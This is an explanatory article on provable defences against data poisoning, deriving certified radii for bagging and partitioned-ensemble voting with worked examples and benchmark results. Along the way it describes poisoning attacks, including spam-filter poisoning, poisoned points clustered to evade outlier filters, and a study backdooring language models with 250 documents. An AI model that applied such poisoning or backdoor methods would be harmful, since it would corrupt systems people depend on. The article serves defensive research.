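# Poisoning certificates from bagging and partitioned ensembles: how a vote among models bounds the effect of malicious training examples

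## Data poisoning, certificates and the idea of a vote

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from training data, a collection of examples that are usually labelled with the correct class. In a data poisoning attack, someone inserts, deletes or alters some training examples to change how the classifier behaves.

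One family of defences relies on a vote. The defender trains many classifiers, each on a small part of the data, and takes the answer that most of them give. A few malicious examples can affect only a few votes. If the winning class's lead is too large for those votes to overturn, the answer provably stays the same. A proof of this for a given input and number of changed examples is called a certificate, and that number is the poison budget, written r.

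### What a few bad examples can do

SpamBayes is a spam filter that scores each word by how often it turned up in past spam and in past legitimate mail. To ruin it, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, needed nothing more than the ability to send email. They filled messages with ordinary English words. The victim's system filed these messages as spam, quite rightly, and at the next retraining the ordinary words began to count as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it. (The messages were enormous. At about 200 of them, one version of the attack held over six times as many words as all the honest mail together.)

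The same group also tried a narrower attack, aimed at specific messages. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's company, products and staff, so that the filter learns to treat the bid as spam. With an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack emails changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages, even when the attacker had guessed only 30% of the words in them.

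*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual terms, untargeted and targeted, for the two aims of a poisoning attack. An untargeted attack degrades the classifier on a wide range of inputs. A targeted attack changes its behaviour on particular inputs or people and can leave its other behaviour unchanged, so a test of overall accuracy may well miss it. Backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger phrase or pattern, are hard to notice for the same reason.

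Poisoning attacks can also succeed with very few examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor in all of them with 250 documents. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough at any size. These models generated text rather than classifying it, but the result is relevant to how a defence should be stated, because success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Certificates from voting also give their bound as a number of examples.

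### From known attacks to proofs

Filters that remove odd training examples can fail against attacks designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five automatic filters. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so they designed three new ones with the filters in mind. One technique was to place poisoned points close together so that a detector looking for isolated points would miss them. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

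Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) argued in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. They therefore tried to bound the damage that any attack could do. In their setting, the attacker knows the clean data and the defender's algorithm, and may add a fixed fraction of points. The defender deletes outliers and fits a model to the rest. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the highest training loss that an attacker could force using points that survive the filter, and used it as an approximate upper bound on the average loss on new data.

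The ceiling holds if loss on the training data is close to loss on fresh data, which requires that both come from the same distribution, and if deleting outliers does not change the clean data much. For the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, with 30% poisoned data added, the certified error was at most 7% for an idealised filter that uses the true centre of each class. When the filter instead estimated the centres from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%.

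Even where such a bound holds, it limits only the average error. A spam filter with a guarantee of at most 7% errors may still get seventy emails in a thousand wrong, and the attacker can make the rival's bid one of the seventy. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, call guarantees of this type distributional and contrast them with pointwise ones. A pointwise certificate guarantees that the classifier will give a single input the same class as before, whatever the attacker does within the budget. It needs no assumption about where the data came from. But it doesn't show that the class was right, since a classifier that answers "spam" to everything is also immune to poisoning.

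### Bagging before and after 2020

Voting among models is much older than its use in security. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, used it to get better accuracy from a single dataset. He drew N examples at random with replacement from the N training examples, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and trained a classifier on the result. He repeated this 50 times and let the 50 classifiers vote, with ties going to the class with the lowest number. Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", reduced the error on seven datasets by between 6% and 43% in relative terms. It helped most with unstable learning methods, where a small change to the data can change the classifier a great deal. Breiman counted decision trees and neural networks among these methods.

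Poisoners also exploit this kind of instability, so bagging was a natural defence to try. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, argued that poisoned examples are a special kind of outlier, and that bagging weakens the influence of outliers, especially if the sampling picks the most outlying examples less often. They tested this on a spam filter and a system for detecting web-based intrusions. The results were promising, but they called them preliminary and did not prove anything about attacks they had not run.

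Breiman's bagging procedure could not support the kind of proof that came later. A given example stays out of one of his samples with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 37% when N is large, so a single poisoned example enters the training data of about 63% of the classifiers. If all of those classifiers could be corrupted, one insertion would give the attacker a majority. Levine and Feizi similarly note that if each classifier is trained on half of the data, as was later recommended, one poisoned example would enter the training data of half the ensemble. A certificate requires each classifier's share of the data to be much smaller than is good for accuracy.

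Two groups worked this out in 2020, and each cites the other's work as concurrent. Levine and Feizi split the training data into disjoint parts by a fixed rule. Their certificate is exact, but it requires that training on the same data always produces the same classifier. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, draw samples at random, as Breiman did, but keep them small. They allow any training method, and their certificates hold with a chosen level of confidence, which is 99.9% in their main experiments.

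Earlier certificates for single predictions covered narrower attacks or gave very weak guarantees. Jia and colleagues compared bagging with earlier methods at telling 1s from 7s. With 50 poisoned examples allowed, bagging certified a correct answer for 96.95% of the test images, while the earlier methods certified none.

### The argument with five models

Suppose we split a spam filter's training emails into five groups, with each email in exactly one group, and train one model on each group. On a new email, four models vote "legitimate" and one votes "spam". An attacker who inserts or deletes one training email changes one group, and so at most one model. Even if that model switches to "spam", the vote is three to two and the email still gets through. A second change, in another group, could make the vote two to three, so the certificate covers only one insertion or deletion.

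The argument holds whatever kind of model votes and whatever the poisoned email contains, so a message containing an entire dictionary still counts as one message. It does require that a changed example reach only one group. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the argument to networks of linked items, where the attacker may change a link instead of an email, provided that no item's group depends on any other item the attacker could change.

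The argument is pessimistic in assuming that a single poisoned example in a model's training data is enough to change its vote, although many models would still vote the same way. This kind of certificate is called black-box because it uses only the votes and the record of which model trained on which data. White-box certificates also use how much poison each model can withstand. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gives a recent example.

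### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The models that vote are called base classifiers. The vote gap is the number of votes for the winning class minus the number for the runner-up, which is three in the example above. Each base classifier that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. The certified radius of an input is the largest poison budget for which the proof holds. With five base classifiers and two classes, a vote of 5–0 has radius 2, a vote of 4–1 has radius 1, and a vote of 3–2 has radius 0.

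A large radius does not help the defender if the prediction is wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) achieves the same effect by assigning every wrong prediction a radius of −1.

Suppose the five models vote on ten test emails. They get four right by 5–0, three right by 4–1, two right by 3–2, and one wrong by 5–0. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is the ordinary accuracy, 90%. It is 70% at radius 1, 40% at radius 2, and zero from 3 onwards, because five models cannot yield a radius above 2.

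No single change to the training data can push accuracy on these ten emails below 70%. Accuracy in the true worst case may be higher because, as Levine and Feizi point out, the calculation allows the attacker a different change for each email, whereas a real attacker has to settle on one poisoned dataset.

### Three ways of counting a change

Certificates differ in how they measure the size of an attack, so a radius of 100 can mean different things. Suppose the attacker deletes *a* examples and inserts *b* new ones, where altering an example counts as one deletion and one insertion. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, the number of examples that are in one dataset but not the other, which is *a* + *b*. The budget used by Jia and colleagues equals the larger of *a* and *b*. For certificates against label flips, the size is the number of examples whose labels the attacker changes,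 and the guarantee holds only if the attacker can do nothing else.

| What the attacker does | Symmetric difference (Levine and Feizi) | Budget of Jia and colleagues | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts one example | 1 | 1 | outside the certificate |
| Deletes one example | 1 | 1 | outside the certificate |
| Alters the content of one example | 2 | 1 | outside the certificate |
| Changes only the label of one example | 2 | 1 | 1 |

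The five-model vote shows why an alteration can count as two changes. When the attacker rewrites a training email, the old version leaves its group, and the new version may enter a different one. Two models then change, and a 4–1 vote can become 2–3. The radius of 1 in that example therefore protects against one inserted email but not one rewritten email. In the units of Jia and colleagues, a radius of 1 would cover both.

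Published radii therefore need converting to the same units before they can be compared. Halving a symmetric-difference radius and rounding down gives the guarantee in the units of Jia and colleagues. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi certified half of the test images up to a symmetric difference of 509, or 254 altered images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, they certified half up to a symmetric difference of 9, or four altered images.

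In the other direction, from poisoned examples to symmetric difference, the number needs no conversion. Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST at 100 poisoned examples, and the same accuracy holds for any symmetric difference up to 100, or up to 200 if the attacker only alters examples. Levine and Feizi write that their certificates are larger in the median than those of Jia and colleagues, but they mention no conversion there, so a reader checking the claim has to halve Levine and Feizi's numbers first. The two units agree for an attacker who can only insert examples, such as a spammer.

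Such arithmetic does not work for label flips, because the attacker is different. Levine and Feizi's second method, designed for this case, assumes that the images are trustworthy, so every base classifier can learn from all of them and only the labels are divided among the groups. On CIFAR-10 it certified half of the test images against 392 label flips, compared with 9 insertions or deletions for the general method. In a symmetric difference, 392 flips would count as 784 changes, but the certificate does not protect against even one inserted image.

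## Splitting the data into disjoint parts and certifying the vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi presented in 2021 at the machine learning conference ICLR, extends the five-model argument to any number of models and classes. The defender chooses a training algorithm, a number of partitions k, and a rule that assigns each training example to one partition. The base classifiers can be deep neural networks, but the certificate requires their training to be repeatable, so the defender has to control the random seeds and the order of the data.

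### From a training set to a vote

The rule is a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a training example into a whole number. The defender divides this number by k, and the remainder (the hash value modulo k) is the number of the example's partition. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash value. If the pixel values of a handwritten digit sum to 27,431 and k is 3,000, the remainder is 431, so the image goes into partition 431.

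A hash assigns each example to a partition based on that example alone, so an untouched example stays where it was, whatever the attacker adds, deletes or reorders elsewhere. Assigning examples in turn by file order would be simpler and make the partitions more even, but deleting the first example would then shift every later one by a place, and that single deletion could change all k partitions.

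Hashing produces partitions of somewhat unequal size. To keep the sizes close, Levine and Feizi recommend a hash whose range is much larger than k and whose remainders modulo k are spread about evenly. The hash doesn't have to be secret. An attacker can work out where an image will land and brighten a pixel or two to move it to a partition of his choice, but the certificate still holds because it covers the worst placement.

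In DPA, the defender then trains one base classifier on each partition and combines their predictions only in the vote. Federated averaging, a method for training one model across many devices, also has each device learn from its own share of the data, but the devices periodically average their models' weights, so a poisoned example on one device can influence the models on all the others.

To classify a new input, the defender runs all k models on it and counts the votes. The class with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and ties for first place go to the class with the smallest index. Since the attacker can't influence this tie rule, the defender can count some ties as safe. According to Levine and Feizi, this lets the certificate tolerate up to one extra poisoned example per input.

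### The theorem and its proof

Let c be the winning class for some input, and n_c its number of votes. For every other class, take its votes and add one if its index is smaller than c's. Call the largest of these numbers m. The certified radius is

radius = ⌊(n_c − m) / 2⌋, with m = max over c′ ≠ c of (n_c′ + [c′ < c])

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number, and [c′ < c] is 1 if c′ has the smaller index and 0 otherwise. If the attacker's dataset differs from the original by at most this number of insertions and deletions, the theorem guarantees that an ensemble trained on it would still assign class c to the input.

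The added one accounts for the tie rule, which favors the class with the smaller index. A rival class with a smaller index than the winner needs only to match the winner's vote count to take the prediction, while one with a larger index must exceed it.

In the proof, T is the original training set, U is the attacker's version, and r is the number of examples that are in exactly one of the two sets.

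1. The hash assigns each of these r examples to exactly one partition. A partition of U can differ from the partition of T with the same number only if at least one of the r examples belongs there. So at most r partitions differ.
2. An unchanged partition yields an unchanged model, which casts the same vote on the same input. So at most r votes differ.
3. One changed vote can cost the winner at most one vote and bring a given rival at most one. It narrows the winner's lead over that rival by at most two, and r changed votes narrow it by at most 2r.
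4. Against a rival with a larger index, the winner needs a remaining lead of at least 0. Against a rival with a smaller index, it needs at least 1. The prediction is therefore safe if the original lead was at least 2r over every rival with a larger index and at least 2r + 1 over every rival with a smaller one. The formula gives the largest r that meets both conditions.

To apply the formula, the defender needs only the vote counts, and never has to search through possible attacks.

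The proof compares the winner with one rival at a time, even when there are dozens of classes. This is enough because the attacker can change the result only if some class overtakes the winner, and the formula checks the winner's lead over every other class.

Step 3 uses the worst case for each changed vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* lists the cases. A model that switches from the winner to the rival narrows the lead by two. A model that switches from the winner to a third class, or from a third class to the rival, narrows it by one. The attacker gains nothing by changing the vote of a model that already votes for the rival.

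The most damaging attack therefore targets models that voted for the winner. If the radius is 9, and ten of these models would each switch to the most dangerous rival after a single change to their data, then ten changes overturn the prediction. A defender who knows only the votes cannot rule this out, so they cannot prove a radius of 10.

### Why the number of touched partitions matters

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* generalizes the theorem. The prediction is safe if the size of the attack, multiplied by the number of partitions that each unit of the attack can reach, is at most ⌊(n_c − m) / 2⌋.

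In DPA, an insertion or deletion affects one partition. Rewriting an email can affect two, so it counts as two changes. If the defender copied every example into three partitions, each insertion could affect three, and under this theorem the radius would shrink to a third.

Changing only an image's label also adds two to the symmetric difference, but the sum of the pixel values does not depend on the label, so the image stays in its partition and at most one vote changes. With this hash, a DPA radius of 9 covers nine changed labels or nine insertions.

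An attacker also gains nothing by concentrating poison, because a thousand malicious emails that hash to the same partition can still change only one vote. An attacker with a limited number of emails does the most damage by putting each one in a different partition, and the certified radius is calculated for that attack.

### An example with eleven partitions

Suppose a mail program sorts messages into three folders: personal (class 0), newsletters (class 1) and spam (class 2). The defender has split the training emails into 11 partitions. For a new message, three models vote "personal", one votes "newsletters" and seven vote "spam".

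Spam wins with 7 votes. Both rivals have smaller indices, so each gets one extra vote in the calculation, which makes 3 + 1 = 4 for personal and 1 + 1 = 2 for newsletters. Half the gap between spam and the larger of these totals is (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5, which rounds down to a certified radius of 1.

We can check this by letting the attacker move votes from spam to personal one at a time. After one change the vote is 6 to 4 and the message still goes to the spam folder. After two it is 5 to 5, and personal wins the tie because its index is 0.

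Suppose the defender had numbered the folders the other way round, with spam as class 0 and personal as class 2. The votes are the same, but neither rival now has a smaller index than the winner. The runner-up has 3 votes, so the certified radius is half of 7 − 3, which is 2. Two changes can at most produce a 5 to 5 tie, which goes to spam, so the attacker needs a third.

| Votes moved from spam to personal | Spam | Personal | Newsletters | Winner if personal is class 0 | Winner if spam is class 0 |
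|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 1 | spam | spam |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | spam | spam |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | personal | spam |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 1 | personal | personal |

The difference can matter because only the radius of 2 covers an attacker who rewrites a training email. A defender who worries most about spam getting through could give spam the lowest index, but this would reduce the radii for some messages in the other folders. The defender has to fix the numbering without looking at the training data, or the attacker might be able to influence the choice.

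The index matters only when the lead is even, as it is here (7 − 3 = 4). If the vote were seven for spam, four for personal and none for newsletters, the lead would be 3 and the radius would be 1 whichever class had the lower index. With two classes and an odd number of partitions, the lead is always odd, so ties never happen. A third class makes ties possible even when the number of partitions is odd, such as 11.

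### No radius above half the partitions

The largest possible lead is k votes, when all the models agree. The certified radius is at most half the lead, so it cannot exceed k/2, however easy the input is to classify. With 11 partitions, the radius is at most 5.

With an even number of partitions, a unanimous vote for any class except class 0 gives a radius one below the maximum. For example, when all k = 50 models vote for class 0, the radius is 25. When they all vote for another class, class 0 has no votes but still gets the extra one for its smaller index, so the radius is (50 − 1)/2, rounded down to 24.

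More partitions raise the largest radius that the vote can certify, but they leave each model with less data to learn from. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) connects this trade-off to a possible limit on every defence. Suppose a learner needs n examples to become accurate, and the training set has N. The defender can train about N/n models, each on its own partition, which allows a radius of at most about half of N/n. According to the conjecture, no defence can tolerate more poisoned examples than some constant multiple of N/n. If that is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, though that factor could still leave room for a defence that tolerates five times as much poison.

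### Results on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 39,209 training photographs of road signs in 43 classes. Every base classifier was a Network-in-Network, a convolutional image network introduced in 2013, and trained only on the images in its own partition.

The median certified radius, which summarises each test, is the poison budget at which certified accuracy is 50%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble classified 70% of the test images correctly, so the 50% certified at that budget make up about 71% of the images it got right.

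The table gives their 2021 results for each dataset, using the number of partitions that gave the highest median radius. All radii are measured in symmetric difference, and the accuracies are for models trained on clean data.

| Dataset | k | Average images per partition | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
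| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |

On MNIST, each model saw about two examples of each digit and was wrong about half the time, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. A class can win with far less than a majority if the wrong votes are spread across many classes. On average, about 1,486 of the 3,000 models predicted the right digit. If the other 1,514 votes were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each would get about 168, and the lead of about 1,318 votes would give a radius of about 659. The measured median is lower, presumably because wrong votes concentrate on similar-looking digits and some images are harder than others.

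On CIFAR-10 the single models were more accurate than on MNIST, but the vote was much less accurate. Levine and Feizi note that if the models' errors were uncorrelated, a vote among models that are right more than half the time would have nearly 100% accuracy. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the vote would be no better than a single model. The rise from 56% for single models to 70% for the vote suggests that a lot of the models misclassify many of the same photographs. The vote gives such photographs a small radius or a wrong answer, and the median radius of 9 is well below the maximum of 25.

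The median radius for the traffic signs is closer to the maximum possible with k = 50. A radius of 20 requires a lead of at least 40 votes out of 50, so the models agreed almost completely on half of the test images. Better models could raise that median by only a few examples unless k also increased. In the same experiments, doubling k to 100 cut the accuracy of the vote to 55.90%. Relative to the size of a class, 20 poisoned signs is also a much larger attack than nine poisoned photographs, because GTSRB has about 912 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

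*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* repeated the experiments with the same settings and reports certified accuracy at several budgets, which shows how quickly the guarantee weakens in a way that a median cannot. Its accuracies on clean data were within half a percentage point of the originals.

| Certified accuracy at r | r = 0 | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 | r = 15 |
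|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 70.15% | 63.15% | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 88.80% | 85.09% | 82.32% | 74.15% | 64.14% |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 declines fairly steadily, to 19.36% at 20 insertions or deletions. On GTSRB it declines gently at first and then abruptly, to 14.27% at 24. The formula explains the drop, because with 50 partitions a radius of 24 requires at least 49 of the models to agree. The repeat experiments on MNIST used 1,200 partitions instead of 3,000, and certified accuracy was 94.12% at a budget of 50, 86.45% at 200 and 61.78% at 400.

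Training time was modest. A CIFAR-10 model took about a minute and a half on one graphics processor, so all 50 took about 75 minutes. The 3,000 MNIST models took 0.27 minutes each, or about 13.5 hours. Since the models are independent, a defender with more processors can train many at once. But every prediction requires running all k models, so the MNIST ensemble runs 3,000 networks to classify each digit.

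All three datasets are small, and these results alone don't show how DPA would perform on harder tasks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) still described the practical implications of such defences as unclear.

DPA is still a standard point of comparison. *Exact Certification* calls partition-based ensembles the current state of the art among certified defences against general poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) compares DPA, with 100 partitions on CIFAR-10 and 100 to 200 on MNIST, to a method that adds noise during training.

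The same work extends DPA to an attacker who also makes a small change to the input at prediction time, as in a backdoor attack with a faint trigger. Levine and Feizi's theorem doesn't cover this attack because it compares predictions on one fixed input. The extension adds random noise to the input and treats the vote as drawing one of the k models at random. After r insertions or deletions, the chance of drawing a model with changed training data is at most r/k. Otherwise, the model's training data is unchanged, and only the change to the input can affect its answer.

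### The price of keeping the parts disjoint

Levine and Feizi could have given each model an independent random sample, as in bagging, but a much smaller one. Two poisoned examples would then sometimes land in the same model's data, and the second would be partly wasted. With disjoint partitions, the defender has to assume this never happens.

One calculation uses a training set the size of MNIST, in the simple case where the attacker flips 200 of the 60,000 labels and each model is trained on 50. With independent random samples, a given model's sample has a 15.4% chance of containing at least one flipped label. With 1,200 disjoint partitions of 50, the attacker can affect at most 200 models, or 16.7%. Certifying the vote requires the winner to lead by about twice this share, which is 30.8% of the votes for random samples and 33.3% for disjoint partitions.

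In exchange for this small loss, the defender gets an exact result from a fixed number of models. With random samples, the 30.8% figure applies to the vote of an infinitely large ensemble. A defender who trains a finite number of models can only estimate that vote, so they need a larger lead to allow for estimation error.

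## Certifying a vote over random subsamples

In Jia and colleagues' bagging certificate, each base classifier trains on a small subsample of s training examples, drawn at random with replacement. A poisoned example can appear in any number of these subsamples, so DPA's limit of one changed vote per insertion or deletion does not hold. Jia and colleagues instead bound the probability that a random subsample contains a poisoned example.

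### The vote that the certificate covers

A training set of n examples has n^s possible subsamples of size s, counted as ordered lists, and each is equally likely. For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and s = 100, that number has 478 digits. The theorem is about the vote among models trained on every possible subsample, even though training them all is infeasible.

For a given input, the label probability of a class is the probability that a model trained on a random subsample predicts that class. If training involves chance, such as random starting weights, the label probability also averages over that randomness. The ideal vote goes to the class with the highest label probability, p₁. The runner-up has label probability p₂, and the gap g = p₁ − p₂ corresponds to the vote gap, measured as a share of the votes.

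The label probabilities depend only on the training data and the training method, so they are fixed even if every training run gives a different model. This certificate therefore doesn't need the repeatable training that DPA requires.

### Three groups of subsamples

Suppose the training set consists of three emails, A, B and C, and each subsample is an ordered list of two emails drawn at random with replacement. There are nine equally likely lists, and five of them contain C. If an attacker rewrites C as X, X replaces C in those five lists and the other four stay the same.

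The general argument uses the same three groups. If the attacker alters r of the n examples, a random subsample contains at least one altered example with probability q = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s.

- Subsamples with at least one original version of an altered example come only from the clean set. Their total probability is q before the attack and zero after it.
- Subsamples with at least one of the attacker's versions come only from the poisoned set. Their total probability is zero before the attack and q after it.
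- Subsamples made up entirely of untouched examples can come from either set. Their total probability is 1 − q both times, and training on them works exactly as before.

The defender knows the label probabilities but not which subsamples produce them. In the worst case, every subsample that disappears had voted for the winner and every new one votes for the runner-up, so the winner's label probability falls to p₁ − q and the runner-up's rises to p₂ + q. The prediction is safe if the winner still leads, which requires g > 2q.

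The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, confirms that nothing worse is possible. Among all collections of subsamples with probability p₁ before the attack, the one with the least probability afterwards starts with the subsamples whose probability fell most. These are the subsamples that can be drawn only from the clean set, so their probability fell to zero. Jia and colleagues took this use of the lemma from randomized smoothing, a family of defences first built against altered inputs.

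In *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) derive the same condition without the lemma by adding up the probabilities of the groups directly. They call their radius tighter because the original theorem subtracts two small rounding terms from the gap. For the MNIST example, each term is below 10^−477, so the improvement has no practical effect.

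### The theorem and its closed forms

Insertions and deletions change the size of the training set from n to some n′, and with it the probability of every subsample that the two sets share. Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues allows for this. The ideal vote stays the same under every attack within a budget of r if

(n′/n)^s − 2·((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^s + 1 < g, for every n′ from n − r to n + r

Here max(n, n′) − r is the smallest number of examples that the clean and poisoned sets can share. The certified radius is the largest r that meets the condition. As before, an altered example counts once toward r.

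If the attacker can make only one kind of change, the condition has a closed-form solution. The last column of the table gives this solution for an input with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with n = 60,000 and s = 100.

| The attacker can only | Certified radius | Example with g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| alter examples | ⌈n·(1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/s)) − 1⌉ | 305 |
| delete examples | ⌈n·(1 − (1 − g)^(1/s)) − 1⌉ | 957 |
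| insert examples | ⌈n·((1 + g)^(1/s) − 1) − 1⌉ | 353 |

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For the first radius, the hundredth root of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 is about 0.994905. Subtracting this from 1 and multiplying by 60,000 gives 305.7, so the radius is 305, the largest whole number below that. As a check, with 305 altered examples a subsample contains at least one of them with probability 0.3993. The winner then keeps at least 0.5007 and the runner-up gets at most 0.4993, but one more altered example would reverse the order of these bounds.

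Deletion does much less harm because it creates no new subsamples for the attacker to control. The winning class can lose votes, but the runner-up gains none from poisoned models. After an insertion, every clean subsample can still be drawn, but with lower probability.

An attacker who can mix all three kinds of change is no more dangerous than one who only alters examples. Because the gap can't exceed 1, the left side of the theorem's condition is largest at n′ = n for every radius the gap allows, so the alteration formula also gives the radius for mixed attacks. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the curves for the two attackers coincide on both datasets.

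The way the subsamples are drawn matters little. The radius in the example is still 305 when sampling without replacement, and it is 306 when each example enters a subsample independently with probability s/n. Chen and colleagues tested all three schemes on telling 1s from 7s, with s = 10. Certified accuracy reached zero at 855 poisoned examples without replacement, 857 with replacement and 868 with independent selection.

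### Why n/s acts like the number of partitions

When r is small compared to n, (1 − r/n)^s is close to e^(−rs/n). Putting this into the condition g > 2q and solving for r gives

r ≈ (n/s)·ln(1 / (1 − g/2))

In the example, n/s is 600 and the logarithm is 0.511, which gives 306 or 307 instead of the exact 305. The ratio n/s is the number of partitions the defender would get by cutting the training set into disjoint parts of s examples. For small gaps, the logarithm is close to g/2, so the formula gives about half the lead among n/s voters, as in DPA.

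For larger gaps, random subsamples tolerate more poisoning than DPA's partitions. With 600 partitions and the same 90% to 10% split, DPA's winning class would lead by 480 votes, so DPA would tolerate about 240 insertions, or 120 rewritten examples if each rewrite moves an example to another partition. The ideal vote over random subsamples tolerates 353 insertions or 305 rewritten examples, partly because several poisoned examples can land in the same subsample.

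The largest radius, reached when the gap is 1, is about 0.69·n/s, so doubling s halves it. For DPA, the largest radius is half the number of partitions.

### What the tightness theorem covers

Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius is the best possible without assumptions about the training method. For any larger budget, there is a training method that fits the known label probabilities, and a poisoned dataset within the budget, for which the winner loses or ties.

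The proof uses an artificial training method designed to favor the attacker. It predicts the winner for subsamples that the attack eliminates and the runner-up for those that contain poison. A real neural network may need far more than 306 altered examples before it changes its answer, or may never change it. The theorem shows only that nobody can prove a larger radius from the label probabilities alone.

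Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, rederive the condition g > 2q by a different route. Their proof assumes that all clean and poisoned examples are distinct. If the training set contains duplicates, the radius is still valid, but the proof no longer shows that it is the largest possible.

The certificate can be stronger if the attacker can alter each training image only slightly. In one set of experiments with this restriction, the defender added random noise to the subsamples. On MNIST, the certificate was much larger than plain bagging's when each image could change by a distance of up to 1 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1). At a distance of 2, the advantage had almost disappeared.

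### Estimating the label probabilities

To use the theorem, the defender needs a lower bound on p₁ and an upper bound on p₂. Jia and colleagues get them in four steps.

1. Draw 1,000 subsamples and train one model on each. The same 1,000 models serve for the whole test set.
2. For each test input, count the votes for each class.
3. Turn the counts into bounds on the label probabilities, using a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The lower bound on p₁ is the value at which a count as high as the observed one would occur only with some small, chosen error probability. The upper bounds for the other classes work the same way in reverse, and the bound on p₂ is never allowed to exceed 1 minus the bound on p₁.
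4. If the lower bound on p₁ is above the upper bound on p₂, find the radius by a binary search over r. Otherwise, abstain.

The error probability in step 3 must be very small. Jia and colleagues want all the certificates for the test set to be correct together with 99.9% confidence, so they divide the remaining 0.001 equally over all inputs and classes. With 10,000 inputs and 10 classes, each bound may fail with a probability of only 10^−8. The chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, even though failures of the bounds are related because the same models classify every input.

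Even if all 1,000 models vote for the same label, the defender can't conclude that its label probability is 1. If that probability were p, all the models would vote for the label with probability p^1000. Setting p^1000 to 10^−8 gives p ≈ 0.982. The other 0.018 could all belong to a single rival, so the defender can only prove a gap of 0.963. With n = 60,000 and s = 100, this gives a radius of 393, compared with 414 if the gap were known to be 1.

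The radius shrinks more when the vote is less decisive. If 900 models vote for the winner and 100 for the runner-up, the bounds are about 0.838 and 0.162, and the radius is about 246 instead of 305. With 10,000 models and the same split, the radius would be about 288. If only two classes get votes, the winner needs about 590 of 1,000 votes to avoid an abstention.

Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure. At a poisoning budget of zero, it is therefore the share of inputs on which the defender can prove that the ideal vote is correct, which may be lower than the ordinary accuracy of the 1,000 models.

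The confidence level has a fairly small effect. If the defender accepted a total error probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the lower bound on the label probability after a unanimous vote would rise only from 0.982 to 0.984. Jia and colleagues also found that certified accuracy changed fairly little with the confidence level. Training more models increased certified accuracy because it tightened the bounds.

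### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, 1,000 small convolutional networks, each trained on s = 100 images (about ten per digit), achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% at 100 poisoned examples. An image counted only if the ensemble classified it correctly and the proven gap exceeded 0.307. If only two classes get votes, the correct class needs about 737 of the 1,000 votes to exceed that gap.

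For comparison, the DPA ensemble with 1,200 partitions certified 86.45% at a symmetric difference of 200, which covers a hundred rewritten images. The networks, the amount of data per model and the use of data augmentation (training on shifted or otherwise varied copies of images) can all affect the result, so this comparison doesn't show which method is better.

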